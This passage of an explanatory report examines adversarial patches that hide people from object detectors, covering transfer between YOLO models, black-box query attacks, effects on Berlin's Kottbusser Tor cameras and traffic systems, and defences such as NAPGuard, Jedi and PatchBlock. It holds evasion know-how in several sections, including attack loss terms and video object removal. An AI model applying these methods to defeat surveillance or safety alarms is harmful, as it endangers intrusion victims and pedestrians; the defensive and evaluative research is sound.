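The aircraft study's different target and the degree of similarity between its models are enough to set it apart. TriPatch's result probably differs mainly because of the measure used, but the test pictures differ too, and only testing both patterns on the same pictures with the same rule for a miss could settle the cause. The same caution applies to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, which reports an average precision drop of about 0.37 across YOLO architectures compared with reference patterns.

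### Patterns designed to transfer, and what print leaves of them

The most common way to improve transfer is to optimise a patch against several detectors at once, so that it does not depend on the peculiarities of one. This does not always help. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a patch made on YOLOv2 alone lowered YOLOv3's average precision to 18.1 per cent, but one made on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together lowered it only to 39.0 per cent. In *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attribute such poor transfer to giving each detector a fixed weight. Some detectors are fooled sooner than others during optimisation, so their method keeps adjusting the weights, and they report better transfer in digital and physical tests.

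Other methods, such as T-SEA, use one detector and imitate a group of models by varying the detector or the pictures during optimisation. Bayer and colleagues found that patches computed on a detector trained to resist patches could be more effective against ordinary YOLO models than patches computed on a normal detector.

A patch that fools other detectors in image files can lose much of that effect when printed. Wu and colleagues photographed people with posters at 15 locations. The YOLOv2 patch had reduced one version of Faster R-CNN to 21.5 per cent in image files, but in these photographs that version was the most robust detector and its performance fell only slightly. YOLOv2 patterns on sweatshirts fooled YOLOv2 about 50 per cent of the time but did not transfer well to other detectors.

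The exception was FCOS, an anchor-free detector that was not used to compute any of the patterns. It was the most vulnerable detector to the YOLOv2 poster but quite robust to the shirts. A printed pattern can therefore fool a detector it was not made for, but one that works on a poster may not work on cloth. The study dates from 2019, and TriPatch's physical trials were done at no more than 1.5 metres, so they provide little evidence about current detectors behind street cameras.

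### Secrecy, retraining and open weights

A supplier might argue that a city is safe because outsiders don't know its model and because the supplier has retrained it. The first reason has some merit. The AdvSerial pattern lost more than half of its effect on YOLOv8n and nearly all of it on YOLOv12n when it was made without knowledge of the model, and someone who copies an older published pattern may gain nothing.

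This protection can weaken even if the camera system stays the same. The best of the six earlier designs caused 80 misses per 1,000 on YOLOv8n, while AdvReal caused 171 and AdvSerial caused 362. An attacker can also compute patterns using several models that the cameras are likely to run.

Keeping a detector's weights secret offers less protection if an attacker can run the software. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's output scores and a limited number of queries. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and had a substantial effect on YOLOS, a transformer detector. An insider at a police force could run such queries, and so could another customer with the same product if it displays its scores, so they would have little need for a patch that transfers from another detector.

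The evidence that retraining protects a detector from patches made for the public model is mixed. In 2019, training from scratch more than halved the additional effect of one patch but slightly strengthened another. Retraining on a city's own footage might work better because it changes the training images as well as the weights, but it might work worse because it usually keeps much of the public model. A supplier that claims protection would have to show its finished model's recall both with patches computed on the public model and with a plain sheet of the same size.

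A city that runs a public model file unchanged is vulnerable once an attacker identifies the file, because white-box results then apply, such as the 74.8 per cent success of AdvSerial clothing against YOLOv5. But open models do not make every buyer vulnerable. Among three public YOLO models, all trained on COCO, the same pattern hid almost five times as many people from the most vulnerable model as from the least. Buying a closed model does not remove the risk, since its supplier may have started from public weights, and patterns sometimes work across unrelated architectures. Open weights also let a city test its exact model before installing it, while a buyer of a closed product can do so only as far as the supplier permits.

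## What a missed person changes in police and traffic systems

If a patch works on a city's detector, the consequences depend on what the system does with its detections. Missing one person may keep an alarm in a closed yard from going off, but it hardly changes a count of 2,000 people in a square. A burglar wearing the patch wants to be missed, but a wearer who collapses on the pavement may wait longer for help as a result.

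### Intrusion alarms

A patch can do the most damage to an intrusion alarm, because missing one person can mean missing the whole intrusion. If someone enters a bus depot at night and the detector misses them throughout, the system sends no alert, and the control room cannot tell this from a quiet night. Staff will probably notice only when they find something damaged or missing. The recording then helps an investigation because it shows the intruder, perhaps with a recognisable face. Door contacts, fence sensors and motion alarms still work if the site has them.

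The failure is more serious where cameras have replaced guards. Berlin plans to use video analytics at three public buildings. In a written question to the Senate, the city's government, the Green politician Vasili Franco asked how many guards this would free for other duties (*KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften*, 2026). A guard on patrol would probably notice a stranger in a loudly patterned shirt. If a city reassigns its guards because of the software, there may be nobody on site to notice the people it misses.

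### Crowd counts

Hamburg's underground operator, Hochbahn, has tried video analytics at two stations. The software was meant to recognise five incidents, including an overcrowded platform and an empty one. According to Head Topics' *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras*, it is good at detecting how many people are on a platform, although there are hardly any reliable figures on its performance.

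Hidden people affect these two incidents very differently. Suppose five people wear a pattern that works perfectly:

| Place | People present | People counted | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public square | 2,000 | 1,995 | 0.25% |
| Platform at midday | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| Platform after the last train | 5 | 0 | 100% |

On the square, hidden people probably cause a smaller counting error than the usual one, which occurs because people in a crowd block each other from view. If the operator closes the entrance at a count of 2,000 and 60 people arrive every minute, five hidden people delay the closure by five seconds. Lowering the count by a tenth would take 200 people wearing patterns that work, and anyone watching the live picture would see them. In very dense crowds, some software estimates the density of people from the image without drawing a box around each person, so a pattern designed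 to suppress boxes may not affect the count.

Checking that a platform is empty is similar to detecting an intruder, in that missing even one person matters. An operator who relied on the count to lock a station could lock somebody in. Having staff walk along the platform first would prevent this, and so would a help point that the person can use.

### Searches of recordings

Many systems store the detector's output next to the video as an index. An investigator can then search for people in red jackets between two and three o'clock and get a list of clips instead of watching the whole hour. A person the detector missed has no entry in the index, so the search returns other people or nobody, with no sign that anyone was left out.

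A patch has to work almost perfectly to keep its wearer out of such an index. Someone who spends a minute in view of a camera recording 25 frames a second appears in 1,500 frames. If the detector misses them in 75 per cent of those frames, it still detects them in 375, and one detection may be enough to bring up the clip in a search. Missed detections disrupt tracking between cameras more easily, because the software has to link the remaining detections into one path.

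The investigator may notice the missed detection if a witness or another camera places the person at the scene. The footage is still there, but one hour from 30 cameras is 30 hours of video, which takes seven and a half hours to watch at four times normal speed. An investigator who trusts the empty result may not start watching before the system deletes the recording. When somebody watches the footage, a brightly printed shirt makes the wearer easier to follow by eye.

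### Behaviour alerts at Kottbusser Tor

Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in Berlin's Kreuzberg district, is one of seven places in the city that the police classify as high-crime. It now has 30 police cameras at 15 locations. The Senate told Franco that the IT company adesso SE is the general contractor and that the firm Staige supplies the software. Some press reports say Staige won the contract, but the Senate's answer is the better source.

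*Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum* (Meier, 2026) describes software that places a kind of stick figure over each person, converts the figure's movements into a list of numbers and compares these with examples from its training. Another component, which the police call semantic AI, assesses the context, for instance whether someone is being hit. The software raises an alarm if the estimated likelihood of an offence is high enough or if somebody is lying on the ground.

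According to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor*, the alarm screens in the police station stay dark until this happens. Then a signal sounds, the screen shows the scene, and the officers decide whether to send anyone. The screen goes dark again once they have assessed the incident. taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg* also describes a second monitor with small live pictures from around the station entrance. An officer might notice something there without an alarm, but the system is meant to spare officers from watching constantly.

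The cameras went into live operation in early November 2026. *Verhaltensscanner Berlin* gives the start of operation as 28 October, but that was the day the police presented the system to the press. Technicians had adjusted the cameras in late September, and tests had begun on 7 October. The day after the presentation, Siebert (2026), in *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt*, wrote that the police had so far only adjusted and tested the equipment, and that live operation would begin in early November with a four-week trial. Meier, writing in late November, also dates the launch to that month.

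The trial should have ended around the beginning of December, but the police had apparently not published a result by then. On 3 December, Amnesty International, the Berlin branch of the Chaos Computer Club (an association of hackers) and other groups asked the parties negotiating a new city government to end the project. In their open letter, printed in *CCC, Amnesty und Co. fordern Kurswechsel in Berlins Sicherheitspolitik*, they argue that the technology has no proven effect. They cite the longer-running projects in Mannheim and Hamburg and give no figures on the Berlin system's performance.

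### What a patch could change there

The order of this software's steps is not public, so nobody outside the project can say how a patch would affect it. If it has to detect a person before it can place the stick figure, failing to detect someone also prevents the behaviour alert. Other pose software finds joints first and then assembles them into people. If this software does the same, a pattern computed to lower the score of a person's bounding box might do little, although one computed to disrupt joint detection could still work.

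The police say that the software does not register clothing. This may well be true of what it reports or stores, but a patch can lower a person's detection score without the software recognising the patch as clothing.

Suppose the software misses one person in a fight because of a patterned shirt. If that person knocks somebody down, the software might not recognise the blow, but it could still raise the alarm for the victim on the ground. That alarm would come later than one for the first blow, and it might not come at all if the victim stays on their feet. After an alarm, the officers would see both people, because they get the ordinary camera picture. The interior senator, Iris Spranger, had claimed in the summer that they would see only stick figures, but she admitted at the presentation that this was wrong.

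The published tests discussed so far filmed people standing, walking, running, crouching or sitting, but not fighting or lying on the ground. In a fight, people turn and grab each other, so arms and folds in the clothing would often cover a pattern on the chest. Someone lying on their front would cover it completely. These conditions probably weaken a patch, but nobody has measured by how much.

A miss can also harm the wearer, as with the alarm for people lying down. If somebody in a patterned shirt has a heart attack and the software overlooks them, the police get no alert, and help depends on passers-by. The same miss may suit someone sleeping on the street, because an alert could bring officers they don't want to see.

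Without an alert, the police would learn of an assault from an emergency call, a witness or a patrol, which is fairly likely on a busy square with a police station. The recordings are also kept for up to 28 days according to Meier, or 30 according to Berliner Zeitung, and longer if the police need them as evidence. Meier adds that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office may then use them for face recognition. A patterned shirt leaves the face uncovered, so the wearer might avoid an alert and still be identifiable afterwards.

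### Ordinary errors and the missing error rate

Behaviour-detection software makes many mistakes even without patches. In Hamburg, a system similar to Berlin's produced about 1,400 alerts in two months, or about 23 a day, of which 11 (0.8 per cent) were relevant to the police, according to taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin*. The system also missed a brawl. The Berlin project leader, Markus van Stegen, said he was sure his system would not produce 1,400 alerts.

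False alarms can make a system more vulnerable to patches. An operator who gets too many alerts may raise the threshold, and a patch that was too weak to hide its wearer may then work.

The Hamburg figures do not include recall, because calculating it would require knowing how many fights took place in front of the cameras. The same gap could arise in Berlin. The Senate told Franco that the police and the contractor would assess the system together, based on user feedback and regular reports. It said it did not plan to commission an outside study because the software was an established product with many other customers, not an experimental one.

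Officers review each alert and reject the wrong ones, so their feedback can reveal false alarms. It reveals little about missed incidents, because those produce no alert. According to *Verhaltensscanner Berlin*, the software also continues to learn from the alerts that officers confirm or reject. If so, it gets no such feedback on a person it overlooks, and the weakness can persist however many alerts officers check.

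At the presentation, two actors staged a fight in a nearby street, and the alarm went off. This one success shows that the system can work from camera to screen, but not how often it fails. The police could estimate the failure rate by staging many incidents during acceptance tests, including some with patterned clothing.

### Simon Weckert's Digital Camouflage

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt called Digital Camouflage in response to the cameras at Kottbusser Tor. It has a print of blurred, brightly coloured shapes. Weckert did not know which software the police would use, so he installed a YOLO detector on his own camera and had a computer alter patterns until the detector no longer recognised a person.

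Jason Koebler tested the shirt for the technology site 404 Media (*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, 2026). When he stood in front of Weckert's camera, the software drew a green box around him labeled "person". The box vanished while he was holding up the shirt and returned once he removed it. He repeated this with the same result.

Holding up the shirt made this detector miss Koebler, but the demonstration does not show how much of the effect came from the pattern. A plain shirt held up the same way would also have covered much of his body, and he describes no such comparison. Holding the shirt instead of wearing it probably kept the print flatter and facing the camera. His report gives no distance, number of frames or success rate, so the result cannot be compared with laboratory tests.

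Weckert also took photographs and video outside the station at Kottbusser Tor. Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets* describes a program in this footage that draws boxes around the other pedestrians but not around him. He ran his own detector, and the police had not yet begun testing theirs when Koebler's article appeared on 1 September. The footage therefore does not show him evading the police system, though the location could suggest it.

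No published test shows that the shirt works on the police software, and Weckert does not claim that it does. He told Koebler that he knew it worked on YOLO but could not promise the same for a system whose technology he did not know. According to Upworthy, he also says in his project description that the shirt is not a tool for evading the police and does not guarantee anonymity. His caution is justified because patches often lose much of their effect on a different model.

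Weckert jokes that he will release a new collection with every new version of YOLO, as fashion houses do each season. He showed taz a pattern resembling a heap of apples and said the software detects apples on the wearer but no person. This is the same kind of error as the "teddy bear" in the KU Leuven experiment.

### The dispute over security and privacy

Spranger argues that the system lets the police recognise dangerous situations earlier and may save lives. The police president, Barbara Slowik Meisel, expects shorter response times. According to Spranger, the police recorded more than 900 offences around Kottbusser Tor in twelve months, including more than 300 that involved physical attacks. Anyone who wants software to help with such attacks has good reason to worry about clothing that hides people from the software. A person planning an assault can wear the same shirt as a protester,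 and the victim suffers if the shirt suppresses an alert.

The security industry has known about the problem since the first printed patches. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Researchers hack AI video analytics with color printout*, Wiebe Van Ranst of the KU Leuven group said the researchers wanted to find out how easily someone could get around detection systems. He warned operators against trusting a detector blindly in security applications. Brent Boekestein, head of the video analytics company Vintra, welcomed the research but argued that closed models like his company's would be harder for attackers to study and defeat than public ones.

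The Berlin Senate withheld technical details from Franco, arguing that they could reveal weaknesses and routes of attack. This secrecy may protect the police system, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system resists a patch.

Weckert mainly criticises this lack of testing. He says nobody knows whether a technology works if no independent body has tested it, and asks how far a city should trust a surveillance system that a piece of cloth can disable. He also objects to software that analyses everyone's behaviour, and fears it will bring the police to homeless people who are only lying down. He told Koebler he wants to show people that they do not simply have to accept what lawmakers and the police decide.

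Civil-rights groups and opposition politicians make similar objections to the cameras, though the open letter of 3 December does not mention patterned clothing. Niklas Schrader of the Left party warns that the system will drive marginalised people away. Franco points out that people with addictions may move unusually without being a danger to anyone. Kurz (2026) reports in *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* that Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, fears people are losing the ability to use public space anonymously. Kamp is nevertheless sceptical about requiring her own office to inspect the new technology.

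The shirt supports the case for an independent test, but it is poor evidence that the Berlin software is unreliable, because nobody has tested the shirt against that software. The Hamburg figures are stronger evidence of unreliability, though they are unrelated to patches. Even if the shirt works, it gives limited privacy, because the camera still records the wearer, the face stays visible, and the print attracts the attention of anyone who watches the footage.

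The same limits make the shirt less useful for crime on a busy square, where there are witnesses and the police want to identify suspects afterwards. These limits matter less at an unattended site, where an intruder can cover their face and needs only a few minutes without an alarm. Evasion is therefore a more convincing concern at fences and depots than at Kottbusser Tor.

Neither SecurityInfoWatch nor the reports on the Berlin dispute describe a crime committed with a patch. Such a crime could have gone unnoticed, because a working patch suppresses the alert that would have drawn attention to it, and investigators may mistake a patterned shirt for ordinary clothing. The evidence for the risk so far comes from experiments rather than documented cases.

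### Pedestrians at traffic lights

Traffic departments use cameras at junctions to adjust signals to traffic, give priority to buses and emergency vehicles, and protect pedestrians. Pedestrians have no obvious reason to hide from such a system, but they could do so by accident if they wear a shirt with an adversarial pattern that they bought to protect their privacy or because they like the print.

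If the software detects waiting pedestrians to request a green light, a missed person waits longer. They will notice and can press the button if the crossing has one. The traffic department may not learn of it, because the junction still works normally for everyone else.

A miss is more dangerous if the signals rely on the detector to give slow walkers more time. Suppose a road is 12 metres wide and the signals normally allow 10 seconds to cross, just enough for someone walking at 1.2 metres a second. Someone walking at 0.8 metres a second covers only 8 metres in that time and needs another 5 seconds. If the detector misses this person, the signals do not extend the crossing time, and the person is still 4 metres from the kerb when it runs out. Drivers can see the person but may already have a green light.

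The default setting determines how serious the error is. A junction that allows 15 seconds by default and shortens the time only when the crossing is empty would fail in the same way, because a missed person makes the crossing seem empty. Keeping the time at 15 seconds regardless of detection protects the slow walker from this error but holds up traffic more often.

### A car that counts as a bus

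Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel studied a different error in smart traffic systems. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, they put a pattern on the bonnet of a car so that YOLO labelled the car as a bus. If a system gives buses priority based on this label alone, the driver could get a green light sooner.

Changing a label is harder than hiding an object. Suppose a detector gives a box a confidence of 0.9 and class probabilities of 0.9 for "car" and 0.05 for "bus". Multiplying the confidence by each probability gives scores of 0.81 and 0.045. A patch only has to lower the confidence to hide the car, but to get it labeled a bus, the patch has to keep the confidence high, lower the probability of "car" and raise that of "bus". If those probabilities become 0.1 and 0.8, the scores become 0.09 for "car" and 0.72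 for "bus".

The change has to affect every candidate box on the vehicle. In the version of non-maximum suppression that Shapira and colleagues describe, overlapping boxes count as duplicates only if they have the same label, so a single remaining "car" box above the threshold stays in the output next to the "bus" box. Because some candidates disappeared or took on a third label during optimisation, the researchers selected candidates by their overlap with the original car rather than by their current label.

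The study reports success rates of more than 90 per cent in both digital and physical tests. The attacker has a few minutes of video from the target camera, or one with a similar view, and knows that the system uses one of several common models. The study is four years old, and its figures apply to the detectors of that time.

A false "bus" label also may not change a traffic light, because many bus priority systems rely on a radio signal or position data from the vehicle, which a printed pattern cannot imitate. If it does, the likely harm is an unfair advantage and longer waits for others rather than a collision, since signal controllers normally have separate protection against conflicting green lights. Traffic engineers could discover the error by comparing priority requests with the bus timetable or the recordings.

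### Warnings to vehicles

At some junctions, a roadside computer analyses the camera picture and passes its detections to a transmitter, which warns approaching vehicles about pedestrians, queues or possible collisions. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the transmitter does not send that warning. The driver or the vehicle's own sensors may still notice the pedestrian, but a parked lorry can block their view, and that is when a camera above the junction is most useful.

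Some systems also tell vehicles when a junction is clear. Missing a pedestrian is more serious in these systems because vehicles receive a false all-clear instead of no message. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second, so even a short gap in detection can matter if the driver or an automated braking system relies on the message. Someone at the roadside would notice the error only if they saw both the pedestrian and the message.

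Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, describe this sequence for an attack that needs no patch. Their software removes people and vehicles from the video before the detector processes it, and fills the gaps with earlier views of the same background. In tests on video from a South Carolina junction used as a testbed for connected vehicles, the attack reduced detections by up to 97.59 per cent and succeeded in 94.48 per cent of frames.

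Each frame took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds, or about 6 to 13 frames a second. That is too slow for a camera running at 25 frames a second but fast enough for a system that analyses only five. The attacker must already have unauthorised access to the roadside computer or the video stream, so the high success rates do not show what someone in a printed shirt could achieve.

| | Worn patch | Removal from the video stream |
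|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A pattern in view of the camera | Unauthorised access to the computer or the video |
| Who disappears | The wearer | Any people or vehicles the attacker selects |
| What an operator sees | The person, in conspicuous clothing | An apparently empty place, if the operator gets the altered video |
| What the recording shows | The person | The person, only if storage receives an unaltered copy |

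The two attacks need different defenses, because a patch-resistant detector cannot find a person who has been erased from the video, and access controls do not stop someone from walking past a camera in a patterned shirt. Hasan and colleagues also found that several existing programs for detecting manipulated images had limited success at telling the altered frames from genuine ones. A separate sensor at the crossing, such as radar, could still detect the pedestrian in both cases, unless the attacker also controls its data.

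## Finding and removing patches before detection

A patch that fools the person detector is still visible in the image, so other software can look for it. Some defences use a network trained to detect patches as it would people or bicycles. Others search for regions with unusual pixel statistics and black them out or repair them before the person detector runs. In tests on image files, the better methods restore much of the detection accuracy lost to known patches. They are much less reliable when people appear small or the attacker has designed the patch to evade them, and they can mistake ordinary clothes for a patch.

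### Training a network to recognise patches

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, added a "patch" class to the objects YOLOv2 can recognise. Their model, Ad-YOLO, differs from YOLOv2 only in its last layer, which also outputs the probability of this class for every candidate box. This adds almost no computing time. Because YOLOv2 can report overlapping objects, Ad-YOLO can draw one box around a person and another around the patch on their chest.

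A model trained on a single patch might recognise only that one. Ji and colleagues therefore computed patches against YOLOv2 with the KU Leuven method, retrained the detector on pictures containing them, and computed new patches against the retrained version. They repeated this until they had attacked four models and collected 200 patches. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of the patches and tested it on the other 40.

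On INRIA, a standard collection of pedestrian photographs, average precision for people without patches was 88.13 per cent with YOLOv2 and 86.91 per cent with Ad-YOLO. Ad-YOLO reached 77.82 per cent on people wearing patches when neither the people nor the patches had been seen in training. When Ji and colleagues computed a new patch against each model, average precision fell to 33.93 per cent for YOLOv2 but only to 80.31 per cent for Ad-YOLO. This white-box attack reused the KU Leuven loss, which has no separate term for avoiding the label "patch". An attack with such a term might have lowered Ad-YOLO's precision further. Ad-YOLO also marked both the wearer and the printed patch in two physical scenes, but the paper reports no success rate for these tests.

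Patches that resemble ordinary prints, such as a picture of a dog, are harder to find. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, turned YOLOv5 into a detector with "patch" as its only class, to run ahead of the person detector. During training, the network receives each picture x twice, once unchanged and once sharpened:

G(x) = x − ∇²x.

The term ∇²x is large where brightness changes abruptly, so sharpening exaggerates fine detail everywhere. The network can then no longer find a patch just by looking for the one area with a lot of fine detail. The loss is

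L = (1 − α) · L_d + α · L_a + β · L_p,

where L_d is the detection error on the original picture and L_a the error on the sharpened one. L_p measures how far the network's internal features differ between the two, and α and β are weights. When the trained detector is in use, the software also blurs areas rich in coarse, natural-looking content, so that the patch stands out more.

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested NAPGuard on 9,266 pictures with 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking. It found the natural-looking ones with an average precision of 91.0 per cent, compared with about 53 for the same network with ordinary training and 31 for a version of Ad-YOLO rebuilt on YOLOv5. Nearly all of the gain came from the change in training, while the blurring added about one percentage point.

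Those tests used image files in which people are fairly large. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* also tested NAPGuard on other collections. NAPGuard's average precision for finding patches was 99 per cent on INRIA but 43 to 58 per cent on four collections of street scenes. It often boxed only part of the patch or missed it. The paper attributes this to the small size of the objects. Objects are also typically small in pictures from a camera high above a pavement.

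### Searching for unusual regions

Jedi, a method by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i.

p_i is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value i. A window showing a plain grey wall has an entropy of 0, and one with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. Computed patches tend to have many different values in a small area, so Jedi marks the windows with high entropy. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, then completes the marked fragments into the shape of a whole patch. Jedi fills this shape from the edge inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels.

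Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90 per cent of patches on average and recovers from up to 94 per cent of successful attacks. A hedge or a floral dress can also have high entropy, and a threshold high enough to ignore them may miss a smoother patch. Victorica (2025), in *Saliuitl*, lists reliance on fixed thresholds among the main shortcomings of such methods.

*PAD* (2024) describes a defence that needs no training on patches. It relies on two properties that, according to the paper, all patches share: their content has little to do with their surroundings, and their pixels differ in character from neighbouring ones. The defence uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network that outlines objects, to help find the patch's borders, then paints the area black.

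Reconstructing the patched area instead of blackening it makes little difference. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that filling the area with black worked somewhat better than grey, and that reconstructing the missing pixels helped some defences but not others. The person detector only needs an image without the pattern. But removing the pattern also hides part of the person. If the patch is a sheet on the chest, the head and legs stay visible, but a pattern like AdvSerial covers most of the clothing, and masking all of it could leave too little for the detector to recognise.

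### PatchBlock, a defence for small devices

A small computer near the camera has little power to spare for a second large network. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for such devices that cleans each picture before the detector receives it and requires no change to the detector.

PatchBlock cuts the picture into windows, 50 pixels wide in the recommended setting. For each window it calculates the mutual information with its neighbours, which measures how much the pixel values X in one window reveal about the values Y in another:

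I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ].

Suppose both windows contain only black and white pixels, half of each. The mutual information is 1 bit if every pixel in one window is the same colour as the matching pixel in the other, and 0 if the colours are unrelated. The paper describes the values for patches as abnormally high in one place, but in another it describes patches as disrupting the usual dependence. The method can work in either case because it looks for windows that differ from the rest.

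PatchBlock finds unusual windows with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the windows into two groups by their measured values. An unusual window ends up alone after few splits. If 99 windows have values between 0.2 and 0.4 and one has 0.9, a single split at 0.6 isolates it. The standard algorithm picks its splits at random, while PatchBlock searches for splits that leave two compact groups far apart, which takes fewer steps.

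PatchBlock then simplifies the most unusual windows. It uses singular value decomposition to break each one into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. If four patterns have strengths of 60, 25, 10 and 5, keeping the first two retains 85 per cent of the total. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend retaining 85 to 90 per cent, which they found weakens a patch without destroying ordinary content.

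All of this runs on the device's main processor (CPU), while the detector runs on its graphics processor (GPU). The CPU can clean the next pictures while the GPU analyses the current ones. However, in the paper's tests on image classifiers, PatchBlock took about 2 to 5.5 times as long as the model it protected. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore clean pictures in batches of two to four, so the GPU spends less time waiting.

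PatchBlock was tested on person detection with YOLOv4 and a patch made with the KU Leuven method. On INRIA, the patch reduced accuracy from 100 to 14.28 per cent, and average precision was 92.86 per cent with PatchBlock. On CASIA, a dataset made for recognising people by their gait, the corresponding values were 100, 17.07 and 100 per cent. The results are impressive, but the paper does not state how many pictures were used. The INRIA percentages would fit a test with only 14 people, in which the detector found 2 with the patch and 13 with PatchBlock.

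The detection results were identical on all three devices, but the time per picture was not:

| Device | INRIA | CASIA | INRIA pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (Lambda Tensorbook) | 0.326 s | 0.315 s | 3.1 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin | 0.782 s | 0.764 s | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | 1.384 s | 1.352 s | 0.7 |

At the listed times, the Orin Nano could not keep up with a single camera checked once a second, and the laptop would fall behind one checked five times a second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless consider these times feasible for real-time use. PatchBlock does need less time and energy than its rivals. In the group's own comparison, it took 0.317 seconds per picture, compared with 1.133 for Jedi, and used about a third as much energy.

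The PatchBlock paper claims a minimal loss of accuracy on clean pictures, but its tables give clean accuracy only without PatchBlock. Some loss is likely, because the published algorithm selects a fixed share of the windows in every picture, whether or not there is a patch. For the same reason, operators cannot use this version to detect that somebody is wearing a patch. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but it reports no test with a patch computed to get past PatchBlock.

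### Eleven defences in one comparison

Papers that introduce a defence usually test it on their own selection of patches, detectors and pictures. In August 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The researchers, led by a group at Xi'an Jiaotong University, computed 94 patches and pasted each into the same 1,000 photographs to make 94,000 pictures. Most of the patches target the detector they were computed on, so the results are close to the worst case.

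Two of the defences come with proofs and belong to a different line of research. Among the other nine, SAC trains a network to outline patches, LGS looks for abrupt changes in brightness, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector. DIFFender uses an image generator to find and repair patches. NutNet, which Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, cuts the picture into pieces and passes them through a network trained to reconstruct only clean ones. Pieces that the network reconstructs badly are probably part of a patch, so NutNet covers them in grey.

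The table gives average precision for people in per cent. The middle column contains each defence's lowest result against any patch on any detector.

| Defence | With patches, average | With patches, worst case | Without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
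| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |

NutNet ranks first in the evaluation, but the top three defenses perform almost equally on average. NutNet does better in its worst case and runs faster. PAD needs about 30 seconds per picture, so checking one camera once a second would require about 30 computers like the one in the test. NAPGuard has the smallest side effects of the three, with almost no loss on pictures without patches.

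The best defence also depends on the detector. Under attack, YOLOv7 had an average precision of 65.1 per cent without a defence. NutNet, the defence with the best overall score, lowered this to 63.7 per cent, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.7 per cent. The evaluation does not cover YOLOv8 or any later version.

NAPGuard located the patches far more accurately than the other defences, but NutNet let the fewest attacks succeed despite only average accuracy in locating them. A defence can break a patch's pattern without covering all of it. A supplier's claim that its product finds a certain share of patches is therefore weaker evidence than the detector's recall for people after the defence is applied.

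The ranking changed when the researchers filmed 30 printed patches. Several defences overtook PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and black them out, hiding them from the detector as an attacker would want. All the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of directly facing the camera. The researchers left attacks printed on clothing to future work, so the ranking may not hold for shirts. The main test also used clean image files, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that natural image noise makes patches significantly more damaging.

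### Natural-looking patches

Most defences did little against two types of patch that look like a picture of a dog. SAC and Ad-YOLO raised average precision for people by at most 2 points. But the dog patches were also weak attacks, so there was less precision to recover. Without any defence, average precision was still 71 to 73 per cent with these patches, compared with 34 to 44 per cent with three patches that have abstract patterns.

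Measured against the level of 92.7 per cent without a patch, PAD recovered about half of the loss from one dog pattern and 62 per cent of the loss from the other. It recovered 66 per cent of the loss from T-SEA, a strong abstract patch. NAPGuard recovered 76 per cent of the loss from T-SEA, but only 40 and 13 per cent of the losses from the two dog patterns. Natural-looking patches therefore seem to be a problem mainly for defences that learn from examples, and an attacker who chooses one gives up much of the ability to hide people.

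Wu, Wang and colleagues built NAPGuard on the idea that natural-looking patches blend in because their fine detail resembles that of the surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* disputes this, reporting little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and abstract patches. It found instead that most abstract patches are statistically similar to one another, while natural-looking ones differ more from them, so a network trained on abstract patches has had few examples that resemble natural-looking ones.

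Their retraining results support this explanation. When they retrained NAPGuard on their larger collection, average precision for people rose from 71.4 to 85.7 per cent with one of the dog patterns, and from 52.2 to 73.2 per cent with a rectangular pattern that was not in the new training data. For Ad-YOLO, average precision with the same rectangular pattern rose only from 18.3 to 22.4 per cent, so varied examples help some designs much more than others.

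### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The attacker adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_hide + λ · L_found.

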